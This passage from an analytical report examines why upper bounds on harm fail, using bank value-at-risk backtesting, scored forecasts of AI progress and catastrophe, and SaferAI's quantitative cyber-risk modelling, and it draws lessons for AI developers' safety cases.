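Over the two periods together, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. But almost all the exceedances came after June 2007, in clusters. Banks 2 and 4 had no exceedances in the calm years but did worst in the crisis. With only four banks to compare, that could be chance, but having no exceedances in the calm years clearly did not protect a bank in the crisis.

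The banks' record was spotless partly because their trading results included fees, commissions and interest, while VaR covers only changes in the value of a bank's positions. A bank with a VaR of $30 million and $10 million of such income would have had to lose more than $40 million on its positions before the day counted as an exceedance. Basel rules in effect since 2013 require banks to leave this income out.

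*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found the same pattern in a larger group of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The data cover 497 bank-quarters (one bank for one quarter) from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed a correct 99% limit an average of 0.63 times per quarter. The actual average was 0.09 exceedances in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Over the whole period it was 0.54, which makes the limits look slightly cautious. The banks' record was slightly worse than these averages show, because Begley and colleagues capped the most extreme quarters at 13 exceedances, and UBS had one quarter with 25.

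UBS had 16 exceedances in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* on the trade site Risk.net. If UBS traded on 250 days a year, its limits had failed on about 0.7% of days since the start of 1999. An auditor who checked only that long-run failure rate would have found nothing wrong. Credit Suisse had seven exceedances in the same quarter, and Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

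The same pattern appeared before the 2008 crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen cite an earlier study of six large US banks between 1998 and 2000, whose loss limits were also too cautious overall. Losses that exceeded those limits clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

A bound can thus fail about as often as expected over ten years and still be badly wrong in the one year when people depend on it. Similarly, a long run of harmless use is evidence about an AI developer's bound under the conditions of that use, but it gives little support once the users, the safeguards or the model's abilities change.

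### Why the limits rise too late

Just after a sudden change in the market, nearly every day in a historical window predates the change. Suppose daily results follow a normal curve around zero, the bank uses a 500-day window that it updates every night, and the spread of results doubles. Each day then has a 12% chance of a loss that exceeds the limit. Three months later, days since the change make up an eighth of the window, and the chance is still about 7%. It falls to about 4% after six months and 2% after a year.

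The same delay makes limits too high when markets calm down, because the turbulent days stay in the window. This may partly explain why exceedances were so rare after 2009.

The five US banks' loss limits, set by value at risk (VaR), rose slowly. The size of the banks' daily gains and losses varied mostly over periods of less than three months, while their VaR varied mostly over longer periods. At the two worst banks, average VaR during the crisis was less than a third of the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days.

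O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a method called GARCH, which forecasts the next day's spread from recent results and gives the latest days the most weight. Its limits were about right before the crisis, when losses exceeded them on 0.9% of days on average. During the crisis, losses still exceeded them too often, but no longer in clusters. The method also overreacted to a single very large loss, setting the limit too high afterwards. Replacing the normal curve with heavier-tailed ones helped only moderately at three of the banks and made the results worse at the two with the most extreme losses.

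A heavier tail in the formula therefore did not solve the problem, because the formula still depended on an estimate of the next day's market volatility. In a crisis, that estimate was the least reliable part.

### The penalty for too many exceedances

Regulators use the number of exceedances to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. The system goes back to the 1996 standard *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The required capital is usually the bank's average VaR over the past 60 days, scaled up from a one-day to a ten-day loss and multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of exceedances in the past year.

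The table shows the three zones and the multipliers in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone if the exceedances on 250 trading days are independent.

| Exceedances in a year | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the limit fails on 1% of days | Chance if it fails on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
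| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

A bank whose limits fail twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, and a bank with perfect limits has an 11% chance of leaving it. Even 250 outcomes a year are too few to reliably tell a 99% bound from a 98% one. The current standard, published by BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), calls the middle zone "amber" and states that an accurate model can land there. Its multipliers start lower, at 1.50, but still rise by a third, to 2.00.

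The extra capital does little to deter banks from understating VaR. Suppose a bank reports a VaR 20% below the true figure. If its daily returns are normally distributed, losses exceed the reported VaR on about 3% of days, or eight times a year. The US multiplier for eight exceedances is 3.75, and 3.75 times 80% of the true VaR is exactly the 3.00 times VaR that an honest bank must hold. A bank that understates its VaR by more than 25% needs less capital than an honest one even at the top multiplier.

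But supervisors have other ways to punish a bank. In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound and may have to hand over much more detailed data. In the red zone, supervisors can make it replace its own model with a standard one that requires more capital.

In the second quarter of 2025, after new US tariffs shook the markets, JP Morgan had two exceedances, with losses up to 50% larger than its VaR. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that these brought the bank's total to six in nine months, which added $4.1 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements. Its multiplier rose to 3.5, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Goldman Sachs also had two exceedances, of $153 million and $142 million, in a quarter when it made $119 million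 on an average day.

US banks had 34 exceedances that quarter, the most since early 2020, when they had 207, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Bankers told Global Trading that such failures were a fact of life in volatile markets. That fairly describes how the models work, but it means the stated 99% applies only while markets stay as they were.

Regulators largely disregarded the 207 exceedances of 2020 because of the pandemic. They had a reason to be lenient, since a shock that hits every bank is weak evidence about any one bank's model, and higher requirements would have forced banks to find capital during an emergency. But a bank that expects such leniency has less reason to set limits that would hold in a crisis.

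The pattern has continued. Only three US banks had an exceedance in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reported that Goldman alone had three exceedances in the first quarter of 2026, which raised its multiplier above the minimum for the first time in more than a decade. *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reported that US banks' exceedances more than doubled in the volatile third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman received higher multipliers.

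### Do banks understate their risk on purpose?

A lower VaR reduces a bank's required capital immediately, while the penalty comes later and only if losses exceed the limit. Begley and colleagues reasoned that this would tempt a bank most when it was short of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, because raising more is then expensive. In 2008, the banks they studied had to hold an average of $1.7 billion in capital against trading risk, about half of what the average bank paid out in dividends.

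Counting exceedances is a good way to look for understatement because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on 1% of days. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceedances during that quarter, over twice the average of 0.54. They estimate that these extra exceedances correspond to a reported VaR about 20% too low. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceedances.

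The obvious rival explanation is that some banks had bad models. A bank with a bad model could lose money it did not expect to lose, which would reduce its equity, and then go on having exceedances without any intent to deceive. Begley and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes lasting differences in skill and shocks that hit everyone.
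- They dropped 2007, to give banks with outdated models time to fix them.
- They took account of each bank's exceedances in earlier quarters, as a sign that its model was currently poor.
- They controlled for the mix of assets that each bank traded and for its exposure to mortgage securities.

The link between low equity and exceedances survived all of these.

Their most direct test uses the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with up to three exceedances in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it reports honestly, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight is probably heading for the yellow zone anyway, so another exceedance matters less to it. The banks' behaviour apparently changed abruptly between three exceedances and four, though the quality of their models should not have. Banks below the border averaged 0.28 exceedances in the next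 quarter, and banks above it averaged 2.38. When Begley and colleagues kept only banks with two to seven past exceedances, the gap was almost as wide, at 0.50 against 2.48. Artificial borders at other counts produced no meaningful effect.

This is good evidence that the penalty changes what banks report, although the group above the border contains only 24 bank-quarters. The evidence also suggests that the penalty influences banks that still have a green rating to lose, which may help explain why banks set such cautious limits in calm years.

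The effect of low equity is much less certain outside the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept the comparisons within banks and quarters, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They take this to mean that banks understate risk when capital is scarce everywhere. That is plausible, but a crisis is also when honestly built models fail most.

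Most of the failures in the crisis can be explained without deliberate understatement. O'Brien and Szerszen's benchmark left the banks no discretion, and losses still exceeded its limits on 2.7% to 6.8% of days. Incentives help explain why some banks did worse than others in the same market, probably in part through their choice of inputs. Begley and colleagues found some evidence that banks with less equity raised their VaR less when stock markets had been volatile, as they would if they chose volatility assumptions that kept VaR low.

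Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceedances with the average at other banks in the same quarter, which would help regulators distinguish understated risk from a shock that surprised everyone. They also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank understated its risk.

If AI developers respond to pressure as the banks seem to have, their bounds will be least reliable when a delay would hurt the developers most, such as when a competitor is about to release a better model.

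### How large the losses beyond the limit are

Regulators can count exceedances without learning how large they were. At the worst of the five US banks, one day's loss exceeded the limit by about 38 times the bank's average VaR during the crisis. It counted as a single exceedance, the same as a loss one dollar over the limit.

Expected shortfall measures the size of these losses by averaging the loss over the days when it exceeds VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now uses expected shortfall to set capital requirements for banks that use their own models, although supervisors still check those models by counting exceedances.

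The purchasing agent's 99% bound was $10 million under two different assumptions about its losses, but the expected shortfall differs greatly between them. If the losses follow a normal curve around $5 million, the expected shortfall is $10.7 million, barely above the bound. If doubling the size of a loss only halves the chance of exceeding it, and the agent can lose at most the account's $200 million, the expected shortfall is about $40 million.

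The heavy tail also makes that $40 million hard to estimate. An analyst with records of 1,000 faulty orders would estimate it by averaging the ten largest losses. That average typically misses the true figure by about $0.2 million under the normal curve and by about $15 million with the heavy tail. Losses above $100 million contribute over 40% of the expected shortfall, yet more than a third of such sets of records would contain no loss that large. An analyst with one of those sets would get a figure much too low and see nothing wrong with it.

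O'Brien and Szerszen encountered this problem with real trading results. Different methods of estimating expected shortfall mostly gave similar results before the crisis but diverged during it, most of all at the two banks with the most extreme losses. The method they examined most closely, which fits a separate curve to the tail, gave estimates that were too high on average over the crisis. On days when losses exceeded VaR, its estimates were much too low, because they rose only after a shock.

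Unlike VaR, expected shortfall also depends on the largest possible loss. If the purchasing agent's account held $2 billion instead of $200 million, its 99% bound would still be $10 million, but its expected shortfall would rise from $40 million to $63 million. With no limit on the account, the expected shortfall would be infinite. Catastrophic harm from AI rarely has such a clear limit, so the expected shortfall could depend largely on the limit the analyst chooses.

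## Forecasts of AI progress and harm against what happened

Banks' loss limits failed when markets stopped resembling the past, and AI models change every few months. A developer that sets an upper bound on harm has to judge what its models will be able to do, how people will use them and how well the safeguards will hold. Most of the forecasts that researchers can already score are about what models can do. Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, but there is weaker evidence that their ranges were also too narrow.

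### Low medians and narrow ranges

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to score 50% on a test next year, with an 80% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%, and it then scores 65%. The range may have been too low, and should have been 55% to 75%, or it may have had a reasonable midpoint but been too narrow, and should have been 30% to 70%.

Telling these errors apart takes many results. If the medians are too low, most outcomes land above them and nearly all the misses are on the high side. If the medians are good but the ranges are too narrow, outcomes fall outside the ranges on both sides. Raising every forecast corrects low medians, but narrow ranges have to be widened. Either error makes the upper bounds too low. A forecast that gives only a single best guess provides no evidence about the width of the range.

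### Benchmarks that forecasters expected to last longer

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results.

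| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Upper bounds set at 90% from the superforecasters' probabilities would have failed on three of the four questions. Bounds at 99% would have held on all four, though only just for the olympiad. These probabilities do not show whether the superforecasters' medians were too low or their ranges too narrow, because either error can produce a figure like 7%.

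The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million.

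The institute now also runs a standing panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In a later wave, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and one or two lucky solutions can change the score a lot.

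Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined LEAP in August 2025, has since scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

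The largest miss that Todd reports came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

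Todd also gave ranges for his five LEAP forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside them, and in the other two, progress was faster than his ranges allowed. A well-calibrated forecaster giving 80% ranges would miss at least two of five about one time in four, so these results are weak evidence about whether his ranges were wide enough. Two of the three successes were also provisional, because they concerned the end of 2026 and Todd was writing in October. Since both misses were in the same direction, they fit medians that were too low better than ranges that were too narrow.

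Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell between the faster trend and the older one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although a model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score and may well go from 10% to 20% next. That habit makes upper bounds especially bad, because a range of five points either side of 10% includes half that score but not double it.

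### Ranges that nearly held

The best data on the width of AI forecasts comes from a survey that the AI Digest project ran for 2025. Most of its 421 participants were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 people did so on each question. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

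| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
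| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

Across all seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. In the Duke survey, 36% of the finance chiefs' ranges did, at the same confidence level. So AI forecasters can avoid overprecision, at least when forecasting one year ahead on tests with a published score and a visible trend.

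These results still cover only seven outcomes, and most participants gave no range. Those who did may have been more comfortable with probabilities than the others. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, and the share of ranges that contained the outcome may have been calculated from the older figure. Most importantly, the top of an 80% range tests the forecaster's 90th percentile, but a safety case needs a much higher percentile, where overprecision is probably worse.

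The ranges were least accurate for revenue, where the median was too low by almost half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. It gave annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's number from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

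### People who expected faster progress

Company leaders did rather well in Todd's scoring. They were only slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. They mostly gave dates without ranges, so their record shows only that their central guesses were closer.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 that ends in superhuman AI, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Their result depends on how they combine the predictions, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. But the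 scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The leaders of an AI developer have commercial reasons to promise investors fast progress, but reasons to assume slow progress when the company writes a safety case. A reviewer could check whether the safety case uses the same dates that investors were given.

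Other forecasters have been catching up. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. When LEAP first asked superforecasters to compare AI with past technologies, their most common answer was "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey wave, it was "technology of the century", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

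### One mistake counted several times

A long list of benchmarks on which AI beat expectations is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because the results are not independent. The same few models are tested on all the benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that scores on those in its survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single general advance produced all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, 2.3%, or one in 43. For the experts, the same calculation gives one in 500 if the results were independent and up to one in 12 if they were not.

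A one-in-43 outcome is still a bad surprise, but it is only a single case. Todd's scoring adds less evidence than it seems to, because several of the forecasts he scores are LEAP's, and LEAP's questions cover the same models and the same two years.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also exaggerates the error. A result in December 2025 can already show that a forecast that AI will score 14% in 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast of 80% was too high until 2026 is over. The olympiad question was about which year AI would win gold, so it resolved in 2025 only because AI won. Any early count will therefore contain too many underestimates. But forecasters also guessed too low on questions with a fixed date, such as revenue at the end of 2025, which this bias doesn't affect.

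An error shared by several bounds is worse for a safety case than separate errors in each. If a panel underestimates the general pace of AI progress, its bounds on cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage will probably all be too low in the same year.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Forecasts about biological weapons come closest to the subject of a safety case, and they have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

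Most survey participants thought AI would not reach expert level on a test of virology skills until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. It answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

In this way, a low capability forecast can make a bound on harm too low. An expert who thinks a dangerous ability is years away gives little weight to the 1.5% and reports something near 0.3%. Once the ability arrives, the expert's own answers imply a risk five times as high, even if their views on biology haven't changed. The risk would then exceed the limit in a safety case that required it to stay below 1%.

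The later estimates did not rise, however. A second survey by the institute, which began after o3's result, asked 77 people about an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one came from experts alone, while 30 of the 77 were superforecasters, and the question had changed slightly. The estimate may also have stayed low because the 77 expected safeguards to be in place. In the first study, the median expert thought that AI that let half of non-experts make influenza virus would raise the risk to 1.25%, but that protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would lower it to 0.4%. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react to news.

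The second survey also asked for predictions about an experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

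| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Here the forecasters expected too much of AI, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off. The percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit. But models that beat virologists on written tests did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. Afterwards, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

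Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group in 2026 was 7%, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. That narrow range shows how closely the forecasters agreed after seeing the first result and one another's answers, not how far the next result could be from 7%, so it would be a serious mistake to treat 7.5% as an upper bound.

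The AI Digest participants made the opposite error about risk and underestimated it. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. But an event with a 30% chance is not very surprising, and a developer's rating is a judgement about capability rather than an observed harm.

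### Probabilities of catastrophe

Two surveys published in 2026 asked directly about large harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing one another's reasons. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, had 272 experts judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democratic norms.

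The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% figure. This interval shows how precisely 272 answers estimate the panel's average. Asking ten times as many experts would make it about a third as wide, even if they were all wrong in the same way. Saeri and colleagues caution that the values summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could push a risk across the 10% line. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is bolder, arguing that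 most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

The 24 figures cannot be added up either, because some of the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone design a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both of the top two. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but 21.5% if they overlapped completely.

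The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% by 2031 for the experts.

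LEAP's figure is lower than the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone, although the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians. The Delphi study also counted harms to democracy and privacy. These choices may explain most of the gap, but a developer could defend using either number as the expert estimate in a safety case.

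LEAP also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the chance rises to 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The 2030 estimate is more than ten times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and forecasters have been getting the pace of progress wrong.

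Almost none of these probabilities can be scored yet, and only a catastrophe would clearly separate the experts. Suppose one expert gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 2%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the second expert's forecast looks better by a factor of only 0.98/0.785, or 1.25, which is very weak evidence. For LEAP's 1% and 0.08%, the factor is 1.01.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because at most one of the scenarios will occur and the forecasts for the others can never be tested. A question's wording also affects which events count. Two days after LEAP's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasters had been asked whether a major government would restrict a release on safety grounds, but this order did not count because it came after the release.

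Forecasts of smaller harms can be scored soon. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, with rapid progress, experts gave a one in four chance that losses would be at least $93 billion. Scoring a few dozen such forecasts, each with a range, would show whether the people who estimate AI harm make their ranges too narrow.

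### From underestimated capability to underestimated harm

For a model to do harm, it must have a dangerous ability, and someone must also have access, want to misuse the model or fail to notice its mistakes, and get past the safeguards. If a panel puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 10% when it should be 40%, and everything else in the estimate is right, the bound on harm is too low by up to a factor of four. The errors cancel if the panel has also overestimated how much the ability helps an attacker by a factor of four, as the forecasters overestimated AI's help to novices in the laboratory.

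They may not cancel out, and forecasts of adoption have not erred in a consistent direction. Revenue grew much faster than people expected, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

The record therefore doesn't provide a general multiplier for bounds on harm. It is most relevant to safety cases that rely on a model being unable to do something dangerous. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for about a year of improvement, and setting that margin requires a forecast of how large the improvement could be. If a developer had based its margin on LEAP's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, it would have allowed for what forecasters expected to be five years of progress, and models would have exceeded that margin almost immediately.

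## From elicited numbers to a bound on AI harm

To bound harm, someone has to combine a forecast of what a model can do with estimates of how many people would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made and combined such estimates for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

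### SaferAI's six steps

The team starts by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that were already common. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It then splits the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between machines, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so

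expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts × *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × damage per success

Imagine 20 criminal groups that each attack 100 companies a year. An attack must pass four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per successful attack by half each, and the chance of success at each stage to 60%, the expected damage rises sevenfold to $175 million a year, even though no single factor grew by more than half.

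The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The team used threat reports, case studies and law enforcement data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test the review, the team once falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is a good sign, but it shows only that one reviewer noticed planted errors.

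Next, the team chose two benchmarks to indicate how much AI helps. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team pairs each factor with one benchmark and ranks that benchmark's tasks by difficulty.

Experts provide estimates in the fifth step. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to assess one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They imagined an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed at harder ones, and then estimated each factor for attackers who had that system. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 questions to answer. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated everything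 again.

This took so much work that the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each imitating someone with a different professional background.

The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer fits a curve to each answer, then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of yearly damage, and its 99th percentile is the 99% bound.

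AI from late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The link from benchmarks to harm is the weakest part of the method. No data connects a Cybench score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the experts had to guess. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The results were also soon out of date, because the model's "state of the art" setting assumed a Cybench score of 55%, and the AI Digest survey recorded a best score of 82% by the end of 2025.

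### Where the tail comes from

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the human experts' distribution of total damage with the simulated experts', rescaling both so that only the shapes differed. The human experts' distribution had a heavier tail for more capable AI systems. The simulated experts' distribution showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for the AI of late 2025.

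The human pattern makes more sense, because people have seen what current systems can do and have to guess about later ones. But it comes from nine people and one scenario, and nobody knows the true distribution. The experts also differed greatly in how they handled their own uncertainty. If experts recognise when their estimates are unusual, those far from the group's average should give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine.

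Ranges that are too narrow can even make AI appear to reduce risk. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers gained the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, and because they often replaced the wide, lopsided ranges of the no-AI estimate with narrow, symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so part of the apparent drop in risk came from overprecision.

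The choice of curve also limits the tail. For quantities such as damage, the team fits a PERT distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. When the minimum is above zero, the maximum is always below about 2.2 times the 95th percentile. An expert who puts the 95th percentile of damage per attack at $1 million has therefore ruled out anything above about $2.2 million, probably without knowing it. The team chose bounded curves to exclude impossible values, but the bounds also exclude surprising values that are possible.

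Much of the combined tail can come from one person. Each of the nine experts supplies a ninth of the simulated values. If one expert's figures are far above everyone else's, the highest 1% of all values are the highest 9% of that expert's, so the group's 99% bound is that expert's 91% bound. If that expert had been among the 34 who did not take part, the bound could have been much lower.

The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about averages, such as the average damage per attack, not how bad a single attack or year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that this probably makes the total too low when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

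The team also set the model's "leak" term to zero for simplicity. Networks of this kind normally include this term to cover routes to harm that the modeller did not think of. If the listed routes give an attacker a 2% chance of success and unlisted ones add another 3%, the model shows 2% instead of 5%. Reactor analysts make the same error when they leave out an accident sequence.

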